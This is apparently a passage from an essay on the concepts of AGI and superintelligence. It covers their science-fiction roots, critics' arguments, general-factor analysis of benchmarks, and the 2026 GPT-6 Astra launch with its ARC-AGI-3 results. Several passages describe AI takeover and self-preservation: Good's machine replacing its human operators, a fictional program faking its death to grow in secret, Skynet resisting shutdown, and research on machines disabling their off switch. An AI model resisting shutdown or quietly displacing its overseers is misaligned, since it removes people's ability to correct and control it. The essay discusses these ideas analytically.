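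They recommend that the field pursue more goals, make them more specific, and give other disciplines and the people AI affects a larger part in choosing them. They would also spread money and computing power across many approaches. As a warning against setting a field's direction by fashion, they point out that most researchers neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken.

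The history of AGI research offers some support for the other side, since Goertzel's early AGI conferences were open to every method and came close to the pluralism that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want. They also admit that they can't rule out that better definitions could remove the problems. But they argue that AGI appeals to people because it promises one grand aim for the whole field, and that people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that careful definitions won't control how they use it. If the field must have a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is a worthier aim than AGI but even harder to measure.

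Giving up the term "AGI" would have drawbacks. Morris and colleagues wanted levels of AGI to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. *Unsocial Intelligence* questions whether one language can serve all three purposes well, since the best scale for measuring danger may not be the best for measuring progress. Separate scales would answer that objection, and researchers could build them without mentioning AGI.

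The idea of breadth would be harder to replace. A government could track whether AI can do bookkeeping, translation and radiology, and find each result manageable, because people who lose one kind of work can often move to another. But if a single system could learn almost any job as fast as people could retrain, they might have nowhere to move, and a list of separate goals could miss this. Researchers could add a measure of breadth to the list, such as the share of occupations that one system can learn within a month. But this is close to Nilsson's employment test, and people would probably still call a high score AGI.

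## The case that AGI and ASI come from science fiction

Writers imagined machines that surpass their makers long before anyone tried to build one. Some critics think AGI and ASI are so hard to define because the terms name fictional characters and plot devices that nobody meant to measure. The history only partly supports this view, because novelists and scientists took ideas from each other.

### From Butler to Vinge

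In June 1863, Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a famous satirist, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied Darwin's recent theory to machinery. Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever and the pulley and were improving much faster than any animal. He wrote that by giving them ever more power to regulate themselves, "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and he recommended destroying every machine immediately. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a hidden country whose people destroyed their machines after a professor persuaded them that machines would evolve and take over.

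Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes robots from an artificial living substance rather than metal and sells them as cheap workers. The robots eventually kill every human except one man.

Alan Turing knew Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951, he said that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes the sentence about machines taking control but stops just before the mention of Butler.

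I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the first careful definition of superintelligence. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", finished in 1964, Good (1966) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's 1998 definition is very similar. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

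Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. In one story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good treated this as an objection to his argument and answered that the machine could gradually improve itself with new equipment instead.

Good's argument also had a scientific precursor. The mathematician John von Neumann said in 1949 that automata below a certain complexity can only build simpler ones, but that those above it could each build something more complex than themselves, in a process that might become "explosive". Good (1959) had already described machines designing better machines in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, and thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

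Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he gives the name "singularity" to the point beyond which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. He quotes Good's argument at length but cuts the two sentences about science fiction. He later acknowledges the connection, however, suggesting that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the singularity's effect. When they tried to write specific stories about future technology, they found that they couldn't imagine what would follow the arrival of minds greater than their own.

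Many of the ideas in the debate over dangerous AI had appeared in novels by the late 1970s. In Dennis Feltham Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one takes control of the planet. Luke Muehlhauser found a non-fiction work from the same year that predicts much the same race. He also credits Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) with anticipating ideas that researchers worked out much later. The program in the novel spreads from computer to computer, improves its own intelligence, gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

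### What the critics say

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski calls the computer that takes over the world a staple of science fiction, and compares Bostrom's superintelligence to a genie from folklore that grants wishes so literally that people regret making them. He thinks the subject attracts clever programmers, as string theory attracts physicists, because it is fun to think about and no experiment can test it.

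*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) focuses more on the effects that the story of superintelligence has today. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities, traces the story through Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the runaway networks in William Gibson's novels. He writes that what used to be a thought experiment "now serves as a quasi-political forecast". In his view, the story lets the companies building AI present themselves as humanity's guardians and draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse workers under constant automated surveillance.

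Will Douglas Heaven went further in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025, calling AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory". In passages quoted in Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, he objects that the case for AGI treats intelligence as a commodity that one can get more of with the right data, computing power or neural network.

Together, these criticisms make a serious argument that novelists invented a being with whatever powers the plot required, and that nobody later worked out how such a being could exist. On this account, the idea survived because it is gripping and suits companies that need investors, and people now treat it as a forecast. A better definition wouldn't make the idea scientific, just as a precise definition of "vampire" wouldn't create a science of vampires.

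The argument contains three independent claims. The first is that the ideas of AGI and ASI began in fiction. The second is that vivid scenes have replaced an explanation of how one step would cause the next. The third is that stories favour machines with wills of their own, dramatic conflict and a single moment of awakening, and that audiences mistake these for predictions.

### Where an idea comes from

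The first claim oversimplifies the history. Butler's letter commented on a scientific theory, and von Neumann was a mathematician studying how machines might reproduce. HAL and Gibson's networks can't be sources of Good's definition because they came later. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so in that case a scientist's ideas helped shape the film.

Even if the idea had come entirely from a novel, that wouldn't show that it was false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone comes to think of an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). A scientist may get a hypothesis from a dream, a mistake or a novel, and other scientists can still test it in the usual way.

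The physicist Leo Szilard did get help from a novel, H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914). It describes cities destroyed by atomic bombs, an idea Wells developed from the chemist Frederick Soddy's work on radium. Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London the following year. He patented the idea and had the patent kept secret, later explaining that he knew what a chain reaction could mean because he had read Wells.

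Wells had supplied no workable mechanism, but Szilard did. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double at each step and exceed 10^24 after 80 steps. If no element released more than one on average, the reaction would die out, so Szilard's idea depended on a number that physicists could measure. He searched for a suitable element for years without success. After chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei can split, experiments in 1939 showed that each split releases about two neutrons.

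So to the extent that AGI and ASI come from fiction, their origin is no objection to them. But it matters for anyone who has no other reason to believe in them. A person who expects a machine uprising only because of *R.U.R.* should stop expecting one on learning that Čapek made it up, although this doesn't show that no uprising will happen. Critics can also reply that Szilard replaced Wells's story with physics, and ask whether anyone has done the same for superintelligence.

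### Scenes in place of mechanisms

Good's argument contains a mechanism of a kind, since better designers could build still better designers. But it has no counterpart to the number of neutrons that each split nucleus releases. Suppose one generation of machines improves on the last by 10 points on some scale of design ability, the next by 5, and the next by 2.5. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each generation is instead 10 per cent better than the one before, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times as good as the original. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises fit both cases. He also predicted, wrongly, that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

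Ceglowski illustrates the gap with a parody. Researchers build a robot that tells jokes and helps to redesign itself. They go home for the weekend, and by Monday it has become tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, so everyone who speaks to it dies laughing. The story seems absurd because nothing in it explains how each revision makes the robot funnier or why the process doesn't run out of improvements. The parody is slightly unfair to Good, who chose an ability, intelligence, that would help to build the next machine. Being funny doesn't help anyone rewrite software, so Ceglowski has to give his robot a separate talent for optimising itself.

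Ceglowski also describes a frightening scenario that scientists could check. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. They calculated that it would not, and trusted the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, so neither Good nor his critics can do the equivalent calculation.

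In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport argues that people who appeal to self-improvement avoid the question of how anyone would build such a machine in the first place. He writes that he'll start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks when someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. As evidence, he claims that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. Coding models have improved a great deal since, so that evidence is out of date. But his demand for an explanation is still reasonable, and better programming doesn't by itself show how far self-improvement could go.

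Detail can make a story feel better supported than it is when the story lacks a mechanism. Ceglowski quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines tiny hidden factories suddenly producing nerve gas or "mosquito-like missiles" from every square metre of the globe. The missiles make the scene easier to picture, but each extra detail makes it less likely. A scenario that needs five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, has only about a 33 per cent chance of happening.

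Even experts find this hard to judge. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, although the invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

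The missiles are only an illustration, and Bostrom's argument requires only that a superintelligence would find some way to win. A chess player can likewise expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing the moves, but that expectation is based on having seen grandmasters beat many people. The prediction about superintelligence depends on general arguments about what greater intelligence makes possible, and the missile example should not make readers more confident in those arguments.

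### What makes a good story

Storytellers also leave out scenarios that would make dull stories. Bostrom himself once asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such an extinction might be more likely than a war that human heroes win against robots.

A story usually needs a villain with recognisable motives. When someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether psychopathic Terminators would kill us all, he replied that there was no reason to think words such as "psychopathic" or "empathetic" would describe an AI unless somebody had programmed it to act like a person. But companies do build machines that pursue goals, because customers want software that can carry out long tasks unsupervised, so the idea of such a machine doesn't come only from novels. OpenAI's Charter includes high autonomy in its definition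 of AGI.

Dramatic conflict between people and machines is harder to defend as a prediction. In 1970, Good considered whether people could always switch an ultraintelligent machine off. He thought the machine might recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. People would lose control mostly through staffing decisions, with no single moment when it happened.

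The idea that has done the most damage to definitions is the awakening, the moment in films when an ordinary computer becomes conscious and can suddenly do everything. The technical definitions include no such moment. Gubrud and Bostrom both allowed for systems that aren't conscious, and GPT-5's scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities were very uneven. Yet people ask when AGI will "arrive", and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once depended on a declaration that it had. An arrival date makes sense if there is a sharp threshold, but the tests give no reason to expect one except where somebody sets one.

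Ceglowski criticises this mistake but also makes it. In his summary of Bostrom's argument, a program "has become sentient" before it attacks, and the machine that turns the world into paper clips becomes sentient before it improves itself. Bostrom's argument doesn't require consciousness, so an objection to sentient machines doesn't refute it.

### Taking a film apart

Going through a story step by step shows how much of it depends on a mechanism. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a robot from the future explains how Skynet, a military computer system, started a nuclear war.

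| What happens | How the film explains it |
|---|---|
| The US military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence | Computer-controlled bombers had a perfect record, so politicians funded a system without human decisions |
| Skynet learns at a "geometric rate" | No explanation |
| It becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 | No explanation |
| It fights back when its operators try to switch it off | It defends itself, but the film doesn't say why it wants to survive |
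| It fires missiles at Russia | Russia's counter-attack will kill Skynet's enemies in America |
| It sends robots back in time | A time machine, with no account of how it works |

The explanations of the handover and the missile launch are fairly good. People tend to trust a system that has worked well, and nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of a counter-attack. But neither step requires a superintelligence. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A simple program with the power to launch missiles, but no ability to learn, could have started a war.

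The film doesn't explain how Skynet learns or becomes self-aware, the steps that would make it an AGI or a superintelligence. A "geometric rate" means that some quantity is multiplied by the same factor in each period, but the film doesn't specify the quantity or where Skynet gets its information. A system that manages nuclear weapons has almost no nuclear wars to learn from. The film gives an exact time for the awakening, which makes it sound like a recorded event, but doesn't explain what changed inside the machine or why awareness would make it more capable.

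The machine's resistance to being switched off is an intermediate case. The film relies on the audience's assumption that anything aware of itself wants to live. Researchers have since argued that a machine would have a reason to resist even without awareness, because being switched off would make it less likely to achieve almost any goal. They can test this by giving a program a task and an opportunity to disable its own off switch. A viewer who rejects the idea that the machine becomes self-aware therefore still has reason to take its resistance seriously.

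### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on AI Ceglowski mocks in his talk, made a similar complaint about fiction nine years earlier. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he wrote that when he mentioned advanced AI, people often brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that they were treating invented events as past cases to learn from. An author picks a single outcome because it suits the story, while a forecaster has to spread probability over many outcomes, most of which nobody would write about. Yudkowsky thought that films could mislead even people who know the events are invented, because they start from what the film shows and adjust too little.

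The same reasoning counts against dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction. On that reasoning, Čapek's play is no evidence either way about whether robots will rebel. Novelists have written about submarines, journeys to the Moon, time travel and invisible men, and engineers have made only some of these possible. Someone who knew only that a proposed technology came from a novel could reasonably bet against it. But this is a weak reason, and anyone who knows something about how the technology would work should rely on that instead.

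*Superintelligence FAQ* answers the remark that superintelligence sounds like science fiction by listing prominent people who take it seriously, including Legg and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The list may persuade a reader to keep reading, but both the remark and the list concern who holds the idea, not whether the idea is right.

Sceptics also generalise from fiction. Ceglowski argues that complex minds would have complex motives, and cites a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs on learning that its purpose is to pass butter. He also argues that intelligence depends on a whole civilisation, and his first example is the castaways in the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, who can't build a boat although one of them is a brilliant professor. Neither example is evidence, because scriptwriters decided what happened. The second argument has better support, since even the best chip designers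 would need mines, factories and thousands of other people to make a chip.

Ceglowski suggests, partly as a joke, that the remedy is better science fiction. He recommends Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers, who had lived through war and totalitarian rule and understood the limits of utopian thinking. Farrell (2016), in *Frankenstein's Children*, admired Ceglowski's talk but thought his low opinion of English-language science fiction was "flat out wrong". Neither Lem's novels nor *The Terminator* can show how a real machine would behave, though the novels may well leave readers more humble about technology than Hollywood films do.

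## Whether the tests of AGI measure one thing

If machines have a single property worth calling general intelligence, different tests of it should rank them in roughly the same order. Regnault demanded similar agreement among thermometers before he trusted them. Researchers can compare many models to see whether those that do well on one test also do well on others. They can also check whether the proposed tests all classify a model that some people call AGI the same way.

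### How psychologists find a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and telling musical notes apart. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*, and the technique he invented to look for it became factor analysis.

The technique starts with correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a person's score on one fixes their score on the other, and 0 means that the scores have no tendency to rise together. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

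| | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 0.72 | | |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Spearman assumed that each score depends partly on *g* and partly on something that only that test requires. A test's correlation with *g* is called its loading. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for puzzles, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for memory reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and puzzles is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

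The theory uses four loadings to account for six correlations, so the data could have contradicted it. If arithmetic and memory had correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.42, no four loadings would have fitted, and a psychologist would have needed a second factor that those two tests share. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. That share averages 57.5 per cent here, but it is usually between 40 and 50 per cent when real people take a varied set of tests.

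The general factor *g* describes differences between people, so it can't be found by studying one person. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no general factor, though everyone could still think. Similarly, a general factor among AI models would show that a single number summarises much of how they differ, but not that any of them is generally intelligent.

### General factors in language models

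In 2023 David Ilić applied factor analysis to two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 language models and the other with 88. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, he reported that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores. In 2024 Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. They found that the scores were positively correlated, with a general factor and a narrower one that covered knowledge as well as reading and writing.

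They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. It might instead be achievement, or how much a model has been taught. A pupil with good tutors in every subject will also do well in all of them.

Ryan Burnell, lead author on DeepMind's ten-faculty proposal, had got a different result in 2023, when he and three colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks. They concluded that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and core language modelling, which is roughly skill at predicting text. The three factors related differently to a model's size and to whether its developers had trained it to follow instructions.

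These findings may be compatible, because factors can themselves be correlated. Burnell's three factors could have a general one above them, as the broad abilities do in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model that Hendrycks and colleagues use. The number of factors also depends on the choice of models and tasks. The positive correlations are well supported, but they don't show whether machines have one ability or several that usually improve together.

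### One number from dozens of benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assumes a single dimension in order to compare models that never took the same tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope *a*, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

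1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If *a* is 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 27 per cent on one of difficulty 2. A model with a capability of 3 should score 95 and 73 per cent on the same benchmarks. Epoch's software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them. Epoch then sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

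The formula produces one number per model even if the models differ along more than one dimension. Suppose model A scores 90 per cent in mathematics and 50 per cent in writing, and model B scores the reverse. If the two benchmarks are equally difficult, the best single-number fit gives both models the same capability and a predicted score of 70 per cent on each test. All four predictions are wrong by 20 points. Small errors would be evidence for a single dimension, but the index doesn't show how large the errors are.

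In 2025 Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, split benchmark scores into statistically independent components to see what a single number leaves out. The largest component resembled general capability. The second mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. Burnham called this component "Claudiness", and it reflected the company's choices about what to train for.

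### Correlation without a common cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern can arise without any general factor. Suppose the mind consists of thousands of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 81 per cent of them, puzzles 64, arithmetic 49 and memory 36. Two tests are correlated because they share some abilities, and the correlation is the square root of the product of the two proportions. For vocabulary and puzzles, it is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. The other five correlations also match the table above, so nobody could tell from the table which theory was right.

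Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Abilities might start out unrelated and then strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, and what she reads helps her in science lessons. In their simulations, all the abilities became positively correlated over time, although no single cause produced the correlations.

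Both explanations could apply to language models. Tests of law and biology both require a model to read long passages, follow instructions and avoid careless mistakes. Training on code may also improve a model's reasoning, which may in turn improve its coding. AGI would still be a meaningful idea if these explanations were right, because a system with most of Thomson's small abilities would cope with most tasks, but there would be no single quantity inside the machine for engineers to increase.

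Money and computing power are a more mundane reason for scores on different benchmarks to rise together. Richer countries tend to have better hospitals, railways and universities, but we don't infer from this that countries have a general ability to build things. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with the computing power used to train a model, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.81 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.85, the correlation among models trained with equal computing power is only about 0.21. Ilić found that the general factor correlated at 0.49 with model size, so size alone would explain only about a quarter of the factor's variation. But size is a poor measure of a developer's total effort, since a small recent model with better training data often beats a large old one.

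The samples are also a problem, because many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, such as Meta's Llama. A sample of 591 models therefore contains far fewer than 591 independent cases. The models were also trained on much the same websites and books, and some were probably trained on the test questions. Results from these models may therefore not generalise to other AI systems.

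Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of long-term memory storage. If every model scores zero, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with scores on other tests, so the general factor will look just as strong without the memory tests. A general factor could therefore account for nearly all the variation among models even if they all share a serious deficit.

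Experiments could separate these explanations better than leaderboards can. Researchers can train two copies of a model identically except in one subject and then test both on everything else, which they couldn't do with people. If extra training in contract law also improves a model's planning and geometry, something general has changed. If it improves only contract law, the correlations on leaderboards probably arise because developers work on everything at once.

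### What a single benchmark measures

Correlations between benchmarks mean little if the individual benchmarks are badly designed. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues, is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from luck. Only about half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Many claimed to test an ability such as "reasoning" without a definition that others would accept.

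A benchmark can also require skills unrelated to its subject. If a logic puzzle requires the answer in an elaborate format, a model may solve the puzzle and still be marked wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers first define the ability, then choose tasks that represent it, and either remove unrelated requirements or measure them separately.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, tried to measure directly what test questions require. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as attention, abstract reasoning or knowledge of a science, and a language model rated about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. A test meant to measure logical reasoning, based on civil-service exams, turned out to require a good deal of specialist knowledge too.

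Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each demand, they recorded the level at which a model's chance of success fell to a half, and these levels formed the model's ability profile. They could predict fairly well which new questions a model would get right, even on unfamiliar tasks, from its profile and the questions' demands. This method comes closer to construct validity than most work on leaderboards, because its predictions can be tested and found wrong. It also needs many numbers instead of one. Its weakness is that a language model rates the demands and may share blind spots with the models under test.

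### Welcome to the AGI era

Most people would rather ask about one machine than about correlations among hundreds, and in September 2026 that machine was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes in its title what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that people will eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. According to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, when reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left them to judge whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did.

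Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which runs the conference series Goertzel helped start, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, test or standard of evidence. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6 Astra* (2026) quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

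Earlier in the year, Huang had told an interviewer that AGI already existed. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Huang defined AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build a company like Nvidia. An agent could meet this definition by luck, and most competent adults will never meet it.

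OpenAI was more cautious in writing. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company's written materials contain no formal claim to AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the company's most relevant test is GDPval, its own benchmark of such work, with tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) found no GDPval result in the announcement or the accompanying safety document. It concedes that a high score wouldn't have settled whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because GDPval consists of separate tasks, while a job can require months of connected work.

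### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most discussed evidence for Astra was its result on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to try things out, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that people can solve every game.

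The foundation's analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two sets of scores for the same model. The rows show how much reasoning the testers allowed it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

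The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model keeps none of its earlier thinking from one request to the next except the notes it has chosen to save. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress a long history when it no longer fits. Astra hardly needed extra reasoning effort when its reasoning was preserved, but effort mattered a great deal when it wasn't. Oddly, in that case Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

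ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the Provider Adapter puts Astra in a position closer to that of the human players, who kept their memories between moves. A person with severe amnesia would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, even if she could reason well. The Standard score therefore depends on both how well a model learns the game and how well it takes notes. The Provider Adapter score measures learning more directly, but it is harder to compare with other companies' results because they can't use OpenAI's software.

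ARC Prize also counted moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra made fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than machines even once machines could solve the games, and it admits that it was wrong. That failed prediction makes the result more impressive than another high score.

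But fewer moves don't necessarily mean less thought. A person may press buttons just to see what happens, because pressing them takes little effort, while a machine can do a lot of computation between moves. Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge into account, and no one has measured Astra's.

ARC Prize warned when it introduced ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's success, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed goals and rules, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. People learn to run a school or calm a frightened patient without fixed goals and rules, and the same action can have different effects. In *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures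 one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test because of the word "general" in the name.

### Astra on other tests

If one general ability had improved, Astra should have gained on most tests. It did gain on most of the tests for which OpenAI published results, but by very different amounts. On AutomationBench, which tests office work with many steps, it scored 41.4 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional tasks in real software, the score rose only from 53.6 to 59.3 per cent. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes a task, up from 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes.

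Under Epoch's formula, a rise in capability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by the same factor on any two benchmarks with the same slope. Astra's odds rose by a factor of about 3.2 on AutomationBench and 1.26 on Agents' Last Exam. A single dimension could explain this only if AutomationBench's slope were about five times that of Agents' Last Exam. Comparing one pair of models can't rule that out, but if other new models improve in different proportions on the same two benchmarks, one number will not be enough to describe them.

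The company Artificial Analysis combines many tests in its Intelligence Index. Goldstuck reports that at launch the index put Astra at 61, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. The model that had supposedly begun a new era thus showed a large improvement on ARC-AGI-3 but none on a broad average of tests.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Turing's imitation game to driverless cars. It states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an imitation game experiment in which people conversed for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked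 the machine 73 per cent of the time.

Several of the older proposed tests require a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a related trial from November 2026, in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71. All nine models earned full marks for walking round a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine.

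| Proposed test | What the system has to do | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing, 1950) | Pass for a person in typed conversation | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test (2001) | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | From earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee test (Wozniak) | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Indirect: loaded no laundry in simulation |
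| Employment test (Nilsson, 2005) | Do ordinary people's jobs | Indirect: 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) | Succeed at eight or more | Disputed |

The AGI Society also warns that if a company collects its models' best results into one list, the list may describe a general intelligence that no single model has. For example, within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to put it into a form that a computer could check.

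### The ten tasks

Marcus often cites a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Both accept that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

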